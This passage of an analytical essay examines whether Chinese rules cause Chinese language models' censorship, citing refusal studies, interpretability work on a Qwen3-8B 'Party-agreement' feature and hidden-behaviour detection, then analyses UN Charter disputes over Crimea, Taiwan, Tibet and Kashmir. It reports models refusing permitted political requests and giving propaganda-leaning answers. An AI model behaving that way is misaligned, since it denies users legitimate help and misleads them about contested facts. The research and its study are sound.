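Liu and colleagues found some support for this kind of overcaution. Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government, even though none of these requests tried to organise anybody. When three of the models had to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, they correctly labelled 95 per cent as not mobilising people, so they could tell criticism from mobilisation. Liu and colleagues consider precaution under uncertain rules one possible reason for the refusals. Other possible reasons are general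 safety training that spread to politics, and the training text.

Models' behaviour has also changed while the Interim Measures stayed the same. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, whereas the later Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two versions of DeepSeek R1 and found the May 2025 update to be the most censored Chinese model it had examined. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a different change, from refusing to reframing, in models that also interpret images. Stricter enforcement could explain such changes, but so could new training text or a more cautious company.

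China's rules make Beijing's position the safest answer for a developer, so a weaker version of the third premise still holds. That is enough for the rules to be a cause, but it leaves more room for other causes, so the argument depends more on the fourth premise.

### Attempts to rule out other causes

Pan and Xu considered two main explanations other than regulation. Chinese models might refuse more because of the text they learned from, or because their developers had different customers, less money or weaker technology.

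Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese training text caused the refusals by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. If it did, a model should refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so Pan and Xu concluded that training text could not account for the whole gap.

That conclusion assumes that what a model learns from Chinese text mostly affects its answers in Chinese. But models carry much of what they learn in one language into others, so text from mainland China could make them refuse more often in English too.

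Language can also matter far more than it did in Pan and Xu's sample. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. Training text could cause such a difference, since Ko showed that even an American model's answers on Taiwan can change with the Chinese script used. But a developer preparing for an official test in Chinese might also focus its political training on that language. We can't choose between these explanations without knowing what the developer did.

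To test the second alternative, that weak technology is the cause, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions, out of 145, that they judged less sensitive. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so Chinese models don't refuse more of everything. This is good evidence against the weak technology explanation.

It is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because of how Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions. They confirmed their judgement by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information on each topic. Topics that Baidu covers are also likely to appear in mainland training text. A model that had learned only from censored web pages would therefore do better on those topics too, even if China had no rules for AI.

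Pan and Xu also note that a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 refused far less often than the three Chinese models released later. They call this only suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it. CEIAS's results strengthen that doubt, because GLM-5, a model from the same family released long after the Measures, had the lowest rate of insertion on Taiwan. If Zhipu's models are less strict than others both before and after the rules, the developer may explain more than the date does.

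Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish a causal link between regulation and the models' behaviour. Their results make it unlikely that technology or customer demand explains the whole gap, and leave training text as the main alternative explanation.

*State media control influences large language models* shows that training text can make a model's answers more favourable to a government without any regulator's involvement, so such answers are not enough to show that a rule caused them. As Osmonbekov reports, the researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 because its training text contained little or no Chinese state media. They then trained it further on 6,400 news items that followed a Chinese state script. When they compared the retrained model with the original, the retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no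 effect.

Liu and colleagues came closer to separating the causes by giving each model requests that differed only in the place named. They asked for help with petitions and other lawful political activities in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about the democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about the invented place. Since the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the difference.

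American models, to which China's rules don't apply, showed a smaller version of the same pattern. They refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. Subtracting their gap from the Chinese models' gap gives a rough idea of how much remains to be explained:

(86 − 24) − (23 − 0) = 39 percentage points

Chinese developers probably use more mainland text than American ones do, and that text could have a stronger effect on their models, so the 39 points do not measure the effect of regulation. Liu and colleagues say that their experiment identifies sensitivity to China but not the reason for it. Their results also may not apply to questions about sovereignty, because they studied help with political activity. A model that refuses to organise a petition in Shanghai might still describe Taiwan's status accurately.

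### A dispute outside China's own claims

If the rules were the only reason why Chinese models take sides, these models should answer like other models about territory that China doesn't claim, such as Ukraine. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty.org.ua and the start-up OpenBabylon asked 27 open-weight models 2,803 questions in English. Each model had to choose among four answers, which the team had labelled pro-Ukrainian, Western-neutral, Russian propaganda and ignorant.

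Chinese models chose the pro-Ukrainian answer 22.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25.4 per cent for American, 26.7 per cent for French and 30.8 per cent for Canadian models. They also chose Russian propaganda most often, 19.7 per cent of the time. These averages are close together, but two models from Microsoft were much further apart. Phi-4-mini-instruct was among the most pro-Ukrainian models, at 38 per cent or more, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning was among the three lowest, at 18 per cent or less. They differed by at least 20 points, about six times the difference between the Chinese and American averages.

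The questions also covered history, corruption and religion, so the totals don't measure positions on territory alone. The team also treated Western neutrality as a bias, and acknowledged that the emotional wording of some pro-Ukrainian options may have made models less likely to choose them.

One answer about territory came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. It accepted that historical ties and referendums justified Russia's inclusion of eastern Ukraine. Beijing has not recognised Russia's annexations, so the model went further than China's official position, and no Chinese rule called for its answer. Texty's team suspects the answer came from training text, because Chinese media republish a great deal of Russian state news.

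Chinese models can therefore take a side on territory when no rule requires it. The same process could explain some of their answers on Taiwan, since mainland text on Taiwan is far more plentiful and more uniform than on Donetsk.

### What researchers found inside Qwen3-8B

Answers alone don't show whether a position comes from the model or from software around it. Researchers can check this in an open-weight model by examining its internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a tool that breaks both models' activity into recurring patterns, called features, and reserves some features for one model alone. They then strengthened or weakened a feature and watched how the answers changed.

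One feature that the researchers found only in Qwen controlled how much it generally agreed with the Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something close to propaganda when they strengthened the feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, the same changes had almost no effect on Llama. When the researchers strengthened the feature during questions about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Party unprompted, much as Kimi did when CEIAS asked about Australia.

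One narrower feature responds to mentions of Taiwan, and another to Hong Kong's status. These are less certain because they appeared in only two of three training runs, while the general feature appeared in all three. A DeepSeek model had a similar general feature, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined the older Qwen2.5-7B with a method that doesn't require knowing what to look for. They trained a second model to copy Qwen's internal activity on everyday prompts, then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models still differed. Two groups concerned political censorship. On a scale where 1 means the relevant groups come first, the ranking scored 0.54 by one measure of difference and 0.30 by another, compared with 0.16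 for a random order. Qwen thus seems to process these subjects unusually, although the signal is moderate.

Such findings show that training put at least part of the political behaviour into the model itself, so a filter or system prompt can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who downloads Qwen3-8B also gets the feature. But the feature doesn't reveal what the developer intended, because it could come from learning to predict the text of mainland news or from later training on answers written to pass an official test.

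The same comparison gives a good reason not to infer a mandate from a feature. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert that the United States is superior to other countries, even though no American law requires Meta to build in such a feature.

### Before and after registration

The most informative comparison would use two saved copies of one model, one from before the company prepared for its national filing and the other the version it filed. Researchers would run both copies themselves, without filters or system prompts, and ask about Taiwan, Tibet and the Senkakus in English and in both Chinese scripts. They would repeat each question in several wordings and have people score the answers without knowing which copy produced them.

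They would also need questions about disputes in which China has no stake, such as Western Sahara, because later training changes how a model answers in general. If A is the share of answers that take Beijing's side on China's own claims, and B is the share that take any side on the other disputes, the estimated effect of preparing for registration is:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

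Suppose A rises from 40 to 90 per cent and B from 10 to 15. The estimate would be 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points. The company's records would then have to show that it did the extra training because of the filing, since it might instead have done so out of conviction or to please customers.

Only the developers have such copies, and none has published this comparison. Outsiders could compare Zhipu's models from before and after August 2023, because the company released weights for both, but successive versions also differ in size and training text, so the result would be weaker. Outsiders could also compare a company's chatbot in China with a model that it offers only abroad, which the Interim Measures don't cover.

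Even the ideal comparison could underestimate the effect of the rules, because the rules also influence the choice of training text, so the earlier copy might already reflect them. To detect this, researchers would need to know which sources the company excluded and why.

If the result is zero, the rule may still prevent the company from changing the model's position, even though it did not produce that position. Suppose the earlier copy had already learned Beijing's position on Taiwan from its training text. Preparing for registration would then change nothing, and the position would count as inherited. But the company might still have been unable to register a model that gave the opposite answer.

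## Who has authority to interpret the Charter on territory

A government rule may explain why a chatbot calls Taiwan a province of China, but it doesn't make the statement correct in international law. Governments that impose such rules argue that they are protecting rights the UN Charter gives them, and their opponents cite the same treaty. Settling this dispute would take someone with authority to interpret the Charter, but the states that wrote it considered naming an interpreter and decided not to.

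### The interpreter that nobody appointed

Belgium made three proposals at the San Francisco conference of 1945, according to *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* (Arsanjani, 2019), a report for an association of international lawyers. It first proposed that UN organs refer their disagreements about the Charter to the International Court of Justice. It also proposed giving the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, "sovereign competence" to interpret the text, partly so that no single state could impose its reading on the others. Its third proposal was to allow any state in a dispute before the Security Council to ask the Court whether the Council was infringing that state's essential rights.

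None of these proposals won enough support. The Soviet Union objected that the Council might end up as a defendant before the Court. The United Kingdom feared that judges would have to decide political questions, and the United States argued that the Council already had to respect justice and international law.

The conference's legal committee explained the outcome in a unanimous statement. It expected each organ to interpret the parts of the Charter that apply to its work. Two states that disagreed could take their dispute to the Court, and an organ could ask the Court for advice or set up a committee of jurists. But an organ's interpretation would have no binding force if it was "not generally acceptable". States that wanted an authoritative interpretation as a precedent could amend the Charter.

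Amending the Charter is unlikely to resolve a dispute over Crimea or Taiwan. An amendment requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so Russia and China can each block it.

General acceptance is easier to achieve because, as Arsanjani points out, it doesn't require unanimity. Arsanjani also quotes the lawyer Louis Sohn's view that practice has established the converse of the committee's sentence, so a UN organ's reading is now authoritative if it is generally acceptable. The Council's voting rule is an example. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, yet the Council has long passed resolutions when one of them abstained, and the Court accepted this practice in 1971. But every permanent member benefits from being able to abstain without blocking a resolution, whereas a state that stands to lose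 territory has a strong reason to keep objecting. The committee never specified how many objectors make a reading unacceptable.

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on peacekeeping costs after some members refused to pay for forces in the Middle East and the Congo. It held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly may divide among its members. The Court also confirmed that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its organs' acts are valid, though national legal systems often have one for acts of government. Each organ must therefore determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". If an organ's action serves one of the UN's stated purposes, the Court presumes that the UN had the power to take it.

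The opinion also explains which Assembly decisions have legal effect. The Assembly can bind members on the budget and can suspend or expel them on the Council's recommendation. On peace and security, it can mostly just make recommendations, and nothing in the Charter empowers it to award territory.

Judge Percy Spender, who voted with the majority, argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Percy Spender* (Spender, 1962) that it would be "anarchic" if each member could decide for itself which costs counted and refuse to pay the rest. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. In 1965 the United States dropped its demand that members so far behind with their payments lose their vote in the Assembly. If two permanent members could disregard the prevailing interpretation of the Charter over a peacekeeping bill, they would probably not defer to one over their borders.

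### Consent and the veto

The Court can decide a case between two states only if both have consented. They can consent for a particular dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. China and Russia have made no such declaration. India has, but its declaration excludes disputes about its territory and borders, as well as disputes with other members of the Commonwealth. In 2000 the Court relied on the Commonwealth exception to dismiss a case that Pakistan had brought over an aircraft India shot down. Taiwan can't bring a case without first gaining access to the Court as a state, and whether it is a state is part of the dispute.

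Ukraine tried to get around Russia's lack of consent by using the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes between its parties. Russia had justified the 2022 invasion partly by alleging genocide in eastern Ukraine, and Ukraine asked the Court to hold that this false allegation could not justify force. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued, but Russia did not comply. In February 2024 the Court ruled that the Convention did not give it jurisdiction over the legality of the invasion or of Russia's recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk. It kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. The Court therefore never decided whether the invasion broke Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force.

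The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. The General Assembly and the Security Council can each request one on any legal question, and the permanent members have no veto in the Assembly. But advisory opinions do not bind states. When the Court advised in 2019 that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago, the British government at first replied that the opinion was not binding.

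Shaw's textbook *International Law* contrasts this position with a national legal order, where courts with compulsory jurisdiction can settle what the law means. The nearest equivalent in the UN is a binding decision of the Security Council, such as resolution 662, which declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait null and void. All 15 members voted for it in August 1990.

Such a Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto. Russia vetoed draft resolutions on the Crimean referendum in March 2014, on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and on its annexation of four more Ukrainian regions that September. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on peacefully settling that dispute, and the Council has seldom applied this rule. China could also veto any draft about Taiwan or Tibet.

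### Each state as its own interpreter

Where no court or UN body can decide for it, each state interprets its own rights and duties. The classic analysis of this self-interpretation, international lawyer Leo Gross's *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953), distinguishes interpreting the law from deciding a dispute. A state has to interpret its obligations to act on them, but its interpretation does not bind the other state in a dispute. Russia can hold that the Charter permits its presence in Crimea, for example, but Ukraine remains entitled to hold the opposite.

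Later scholars have kept the distinction. *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (2016) uses "auto-interpretation" for a reading of a rule by one of the parties it applies to. It contrasts this with authentic interpretation, which has the same legal value as the rule. Lawyers have traditionally given the greatest authority to a reading that all parties to a treaty agree on.

Zarbiyev (2023) writes in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making* that no treaty specifies how much weight anyone's reading deserves, and that attempts to specify it have usually met resistance. A reading by one state carries no special weight because it comes from only one party and may be self-serving. Courts and other bodies can be more persuasive because they are independent, even when they have no power to bind. Spender similarly argued that one party's conduct after signing a treaty can't prove that the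 others shared its understanding.

Governments' best legal argument for their official positions is that states may interpret international law for themselves. A government has to know where its border runs before it can print maps, collect taxes or issue passports, and it can't wait for a court that may never have jurisdiction. *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts*, a 2016 book chapter, observes that international law has always relied on states' own assessment of facts and law. On this view, China does nothing unusual when it decides for itself that Taiwan is Chinese and writes that into its laws.

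Under Gross's distinction, China can make its reading of the Charter binding on Alibaba through Chinese law, which determines what Alibaba may publish in China. This doesn't turn Beijing's claim into a finding of international law that Japan, or a Japanese user of Qwen, has to accept. A national model describes the legal situation correctly if it attributes the claim to Beijing, but overstates the claim's authority if it presents it as settled law.

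### Territorial integrity against self-determination

The Charter's principles of territorial integrity and self-determination can conflict when part of a state's population wants to secede. The fullest attempt to reconcile them is the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote.

The Declaration gives all peoples the right to determine their political status freely, whether by forming an independent state, associating or merging with another state, or choosing any other status. Under what lawyers call the safeguard clause, nothing in the passage on self-determination authorises breaking up a state that respects equal rights and self-determination and has a government representing its whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour".

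Most governments read the clause as protection for existing states. Some lawyers also infer that a state that excludes or persecutes part of its people loses this protection, and that the mistreated people may secede as a last resort, a theory known as remedial secession. The inference is possible, but the text doesn't require it, since a clause that withholds permission in one case does not necessarily grant it in every other. The Declaration also doesn't define "a people". Supporters of a claim by Tibetans, Kashmiris or the inhabitants of Taiwan or Crimea can describe the group as a people, while opponents can describe it as a minority or a regional population.

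The Declaration is clearer on force. It denies legal recognition to any acquisition of territory by the threat or use of force. It also forbids states to use force to violate international lines of demarcation that they have agreed to respect. The second rule covers some ceasefire lines even where title to the land on either side is unsettled.

The International Court of Justice had a chance to resolve the conflict after Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. Serbia persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the Court answered, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law.

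The judges reached this answer by asking whether international law prohibits declarations of independence. They found a long history of such declarations that other states had not regarded as illegal in themselves. Several governments had argued that the principle of territorial integrity implies a ban, but the Court held that it applies only to "relations between States", so a group inside a state doesn't breach it by issuing a declaration. The Security Council had condemned earlier declarations in Southern Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Serb part of Bosnia. The Court attributed their illegality to unlawful force or other grave violations of international law, not to their being unilateral.

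The International Court of Justice also held that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not break resolution 1244, which had placed Kosovo under UN administration, or the UN's rules for Kosovo's provisional institutions. It reasoned that the declaration did not break those rules because its signers had not acted as those institutions.

The International Court of Justice did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether other countries had been right to recognise it, or whether its people had a right to secede. It noted "radically different views" among governments on whether self-determination ever permits secession outside colonial rule and foreign domination, and said it did not need to choose between them. The absence of a prohibition on an act does not establish a right to perform it, so citing the opinion as proof that Kosovo, Crimea or Taiwan may lawfully become independent overstates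 what the judges held.

Critics thought even the narrow answer went too far. Koroma argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* that the declaration violated Serbia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. During the proceedings, China similarly called respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity the basic norm of international relations, in a statement reproduced in Talmon's *General Course Reader* (2012). Russia told the Court in 2009 that a people might be able to secede without its state's consent, but only in extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack by that state that threatened the people's existence.

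### Ukraine

Within four years, Russia used the Kosovo opinion to support its annexation of Crimea. Crimea's parliament cited the opinion in its declaration of independence on 11 March 2014, and President Putin quoted it a week later when he announced that Crimea would join Russia. He also invoked the Charter's principle of self-determination. According to the official results, almost 97 per cent of voters in the Crimean referendum had voted to join Russia.

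The General Assembly rejected this reading, and later rejected Russia's reasons for the wider war:

| Resolution | Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68/262 | 27 March 2014 | Crimea | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| ES-11/1 | 2 March 2022 | The invasion | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| ES-11/4 | 12 October 2022 | Four more annexed regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |

In resolution 68/262, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its internationally recognised borders. It held that the Crimean referendum had no validity and asked states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. In ES-11/1, it deplored Russia's "aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4) and demanded that Russia withdraw completely. In ES-11/4, it declared the annexations of September 2022 invalid and asked Russia to reverse them.

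All three resolutions are recommendations, so they do not legally oblige Russia to withdraw. Russia's duty to respect Ukraine's borders comes from the Charter and from customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The resolutions are evidence of how other states read those rules. Of the UN's 193 members, 143 (74 per cent) voted for ES-11/4, and only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in voting against it. This is about as close to general acceptance as a reading of the Charter can come when a permanent member of the Security Council opposes it.

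Abstentions are harder to interpret. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population, abstained on all three resolutions. But neither has recognised the annexations, so their abstentions more likely reflect reluctance to confront Russia than agreement with it. The majority is not fixed either. In February 2025, another resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity passed with only 93 votes in favour, 18 against and 65 abstentions. The United States voted against it while promoting its own peace text, which suggests a change in diplomacy rather than a new view of who owns Crimea.

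Russia has a more detailed legal case than these votes suggest. It recognised Donetsk and Luhansk as independent states on 21 February 2022 and signed treaties of mutual assistance with them. Three days later Putin announced the invasion as collective self-defence under Article 51, and Russia sent the text of the speech to the UN as its formal notice. When he announced the annexations in September, he cited the right to self-determination in Article 1. He argued, in effect, that two peoples left a state that was attacking them, asked Russia for help, and later chose to join it.

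Each step has a serious weakness. Article 51 refers to an armed attack on a UN member, which neither region was, and no member except Russia had formally recognised them as states when the invasion began. If Russia could create a right of self-defence by recognising part of a neighbour's territory, the ban on force would offer little protection. The Crimean argument fails under the opinion it relies on. The International Court of Justice distinguished Kosovo's declaration from those connected with unlawful force, and Russian soldiers already controlled Crimea when its parliament declared independence. The court also considered only a declaration of independence, not the transfer of territory to another state. The referendum ballot let voters choose between joining Russia and restoring Crimea's 1992 constitution, with no option to keep the existing arrangement.

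No court has ruled on title to Crimea, and none may ever have jurisdiction to do so. Still, the available evidence weighs strongly against Russia's claim, because most states have rejected its reading of the Charter and very few have recognised the annexation.

### Taiwan

Resolution 2758 of 25 October 1971, the resolution that governments cite most often about Taiwan, does not mention the island. In it, the General Assembly decided by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, "to restore all its rights to the People's Republic of China". It recognised the People's Republic's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the leader of the Republic of China government in Taipei.

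Unlike the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine, Resolution 2758 had immediate legal effect, because the Assembly was deciding who represents a member state at the UN. The PRC's right to China's seat is therefore settled, but governments disagree about whether the Assembly also settled sovereignty over Taiwan.

Beijing holds in its 2022 white paper that General Assembly resolution 2758 resolved the representation of the whole country, Taiwan included, and left no room for "two Chinas". It can point out that the government the Assembly expelled was governing Taiwan at the time and claimed to represent all of China. The United States had drafted an alternative that would have given both governments seats, but the Assembly passed resolution 2758 first and never voted on the US draft. UN practice since then also favours Beijing. UN documents use the name "Taiwan, Province of China", and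 the UN's legal office has advised that the UN considers Taiwan a province with no separate status.

Taipei, Washington and the European Parliament hold that Resolution 2758 settled only who represents China at the UN. This reading fits the resolution better, because its text contains no statement about territory. It also fits the Assembly's powers, since a body that can't award territory can't have transferred Taiwan by deciding who should occupy a seat. The Assembly's failure to adopt the American draft on dual representation doesn't show what it thought about title to Taiwan.

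The UN's own practice has also drawn objections. In 2007 the Secretariat returned Taiwan's membership application, explaining that under resolution 2758 the UN regarded the island as part of China. The United States protested that UN members did not universally hold this view. Under the San Francisco standard, an organ's interpretation is authoritative only if it is generally accepted, and many governments have avoided endorsing this one. The United States "acknowledges" Beijing's position, Canada "takes note" of it, and Japan "fully understands and respects" it. Other governments have explicitly agreed that Taiwan belongs to China. The number of these governments strengthens Beijing's diplomatic position but does not commit the states that chose more careful wording.

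Anyone who sets resolution 2758 aside needs another basis for title to Taiwan, and the older documents are inconsistent too. In the 1943 Cairo Declaration, the Allied leaders announced that Japan would return Taiwan to the Republic of China. In the 1951 peace treaty, which neither Chinese government signed, Japan renounced the island without naming a recipient. Beijing relies on the Cairo Declaration and claims to have succeeded the Republic of China in all its rights. Supporters of a separate Taiwan rely on the treaty's omission of a recipient, on more than 75 years of separate government, or on self-determination.

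The uncertainty extends to the use of force. Beijing treats a possible war over Taiwan as an internal matter, which would put it outside Article 2(4)'s ban on force between states. Its opponents answer that the article protects Taiwan as a state, or at least as a territory that has long governed itself behind a stable boundary. No UN organ has chosen between these views, and neither side can point to a decision on sovereignty over Taiwan or to a reading of the Charter on that question that states generally accept.

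### Tibet

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on Tibet while the PRC was still outside the UN. In October 1959 it called for respect for the Tibetans' human rights and their distinctive cultural and religious life (resolution 1353, passed by 45 votes to 9 with 26 abstentions). In December 1961 it went further, calling for an end to practices that deprived Tibetans of their rights, "including their right to self-determination" (resolution 1723, passed by 56 votes to 11 with 29 abstentions). In December 1965 it reaffirmed both resolutions (resolution 2079, passed by 43 votes to 26 with 22 abstentions).

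None of these resolutions names a sovereign over Tibet or calls for independence. The 1961 text gives the Tibetan case the most support because it treats Tibetans as a people, but self-determination can mean autonomy within a state, which the exile administration now seeks instead of independence. The resolutions were also recommendations, and support for them had fallen by 1965.

Later recognition practice favours China. India recognised the Tibet Autonomous Region as part of the PRC in a 2003 joint declaration. Britain had long accepted only that China had a special position in Tibet, on the understanding that Tibet was autonomous. In 2008 it abandoned that view and stated that, like every other EU member and the United States, it regarded Tibet as part of China. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law calling for a peaceful resolution of the dispute between Tibetans and Beijing. President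 Biden signed it but stated that American policy still recognised Tibet as part of China. No government today recognises Tibet as an independent state.

These acts support the claim that states generally accept China's sovereignty over Tibet today. They don't establish that Tibet has been Chinese since ancient times, as Beijing maintains, or that China acted lawfully when its army entered in 1950. Supporters of Tibetan independence argue that Tibet was a state in all but recognition after 1912, and that the entry was therefore an unlawful conquest. A chatbot can accurately report today's near-universal recognition of China's sovereignty without adopting Beijing's account of the past.

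### Kashmir

The Security Council agreed on a method for deciding sovereignty over Kashmir, but India and Pakistan never carried it out. The ruler of Jammu and Kashmir acceded to India in October 1947, after armed tribesmen had invaded from Pakistan, and India complained to the Council in January 1948. In resolution 47 of April 1948, the Council recommended that Pakistan secure the withdrawal of the tribesmen and of its own nationals who had come to fight. India would then reduce its forces to the minimum needed for public order, and the inhabitants would choose between India and Pakistan in a free and impartial plebiscite.

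A UN commission added a more detailed truce plan in August 1948 and principles for the plebiscite in January 1949. India and Pakistan accepted both, then blamed each other when neither the full troop withdrawals nor the vote took place. In resolutions 91 of 1951 and 122 of 1957, the Security Council stated that decisions by a constituent assembly in Indian-governed Kashmir would not settle the region's status. The Soviet Union vetoed further draft resolutions in 1957 and 1962. After the 1971 war, resolution 307 demanded a lasting ceasefire and did not mention a plebiscite.

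India considers Kashmir's accession legally complete. It argues that the plebiscite depended on a Pakistani withdrawal that never happened, that the Security Council only made recommendations, and that Kashmiris have since taken part in Indian elections. It also says the Simla Agreement of 1972 left the UN without a role, because the two countries agreed to settle their differences bilaterally or by other peaceful means they both accepted.

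Pakistan reads the same documents as an unfulfilled promise. It blames India for the failure to agree on withdrawals, and argues that India can't replace a plebiscite with elections that don't let voters choose which country to belong to. It also argues that the Simla Agreement did not cancel the earlier resolutions, because it affirmed that the Charter's principles would govern relations between the two states.

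Pakistan is right that elections under Indian rule are not the vote both governments agreed to, and the Security Council confirmed this in 1951 and 1957. But the Council also set out a sequence that began with Pakistan's withdrawal, as India argues. Because both governments accepted the commission's plans, the plebiscite has more weight than an ordinary recommendation would. However, they agreed only on a procedure, and the plans don't say who holds title if it fails. The plans also left out the option of independence, which some Kashmiris want, and China's claim to Aksai Chin.

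The law on force is more definite. Under the Simla Agreement, neither India nor Pakistan may alter the Line of Control unilaterally or use force to violate it. In 1970, the UN General Assembly had already stated a general duty not to violate such lines by force. Both sides can therefore have a duty to respect the line even though neither accepts it as a border. This hasn't prevented disagreements about self-defence. When India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-governed Kashmir in May 2025, it described its action as a response to terrorism, and Pakistan claimed the right to respond under Article 51.

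### Rejected readings and open ones

| Question | Strongest evidence | How far states or the UN have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq's annexation of Kuwait valid? | Binding Council decision, 1990 | No, with binding force |
| Are Russia's annexations in Ukraine valid? | Assembly recommendations, up to 143 votes | No, according to most states, but without binding force |
| Who represents China at the UN? | Assembly decision, 1971 | The PRC, with effect throughout the UN |
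| Who holds sovereignty over Taiwan? | Conflicting treaties and statements | Open |
| Is Tibet part of China today? | Recognition by other states | Yes, in the practice of states, but without a ruling |
| What does self-determination entitle Tibetans to? | Assembly recommendation, 1961 | Open |
| Who holds sovereignty over Kashmir? | Council recommendation of a plebiscite, 1948 | Open |

Some readings of the Charter are better than others, even though no one has final authority to interpret it. Most states have rejected Russia's claim that the Charter permits its annexations, but states have no comparable agreement about sovereignty over Taiwan or Kashmir. A model's output misstates the law if it presents Crimea's status as being as uncertain as Kashmir's, or Beijing's reading of resolution 2758 as the UN's definitive position on Taiwan.

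The Charter's vocabulary does little to distinguish these cases, because all the parties use it. Ukraine appeals to territorial integrity and Russia to self-determination. In the Taiwan dispute, Beijing appeals to territorial integrity and supporters of a separate Taiwan to self-determination. Over Kashmir, India appeals to territorial integrity and Pakistan to self-determination. A developer could instruct a Russian and a Ukrainian model to apply the UN Charter and get opposite answers about Crimea, each with correct article numbers. To get a definite answer, the developer would also have to specify whether to follow the home government's reading, a court's or that of a majority of states. Even then, following the majority would give an answer on Crimea but not on who holds sovereignty over Kashmir.

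## What neutrality about territory could mean

A developer can instruct a model to be neutral about territory and still not know what it will write, because at least six policies could pass for neutrality:

- Refusal: the model declines any question whose answer would state or imply who holds sovereignty over a territory on the developer's list.
- Attribution: the model reports what each party claims and on what grounds, and asserts none of the claims itself.
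- Control: the model states who governs the territory and leaves title aside.
- Majority: the model gives, as its own answer, the position that more than half of the world's states hold.
- UN: the model gives the findings of UN bodies and international courts, and where they have decided nothing, it states that.
- Local law: the model gives whatever answer the law requires where the user is, and a default answer where the law requires none.

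Each policy requires the developer to make a decision first. A refusal policy requires a list of the territories it covers, and an attribution policy requires a list of the parties whose positions the model will report. The majority policy requires a way of counting states, and the UN policy requires a decision about which UN bodies count. Even a policy based on who controls the territory requires a rule for front lines that move.

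The local-law policy is circular inside disputed territory. Before the model can tell a user in Simferopol, Crimea's capital, whether Crimea is part of Russia, the developer has to decide whether Russian or Ukrainian law applies there. In practice a company would probably obey whichever government can punish it, and the policy would become a version of deferring to whoever controls the territory.

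### Crimea and Taiwan under each policy

| Policy | "Is Crimea part of Russia?" | Favours | "Is Taiwan a country?" | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss disputed territory." | Mostly Russia | "I can't discuss disputed territory." | Mostly Beijing |
| Attribution | "Russia claims that Crimea joined it after a referendum in 2014. Ukraine regards Crimea as its own territory under occupation." | Russia, slightly | "Taipei considers the Republic of China (Taiwan) a sovereign state. Beijing considers Taiwan a province of the People's Republic." | Neither clearly |
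| Control | "Russia has governed Crimea since 2014." | Russia | "Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. The People's Republic has never governed it." | Taipei |
| Majority | "No. Most states regard it as part of Ukraine." | Ukraine | "No. Most states regard Taiwan as part of China." | Beijing |
| UN | "No. The General Assembly has rejected the annexation, though no court has ruled on title." | Ukraine | "The UN treats Taiwan as a province of China. No court has ruled on sovereignty over it." | Beijing |
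| Local law | In Russia, "Yes." In Ukraine, "No." Elsewhere, the default. | The user's government | In mainland China, "No." In most other places, the default. | Beijing |

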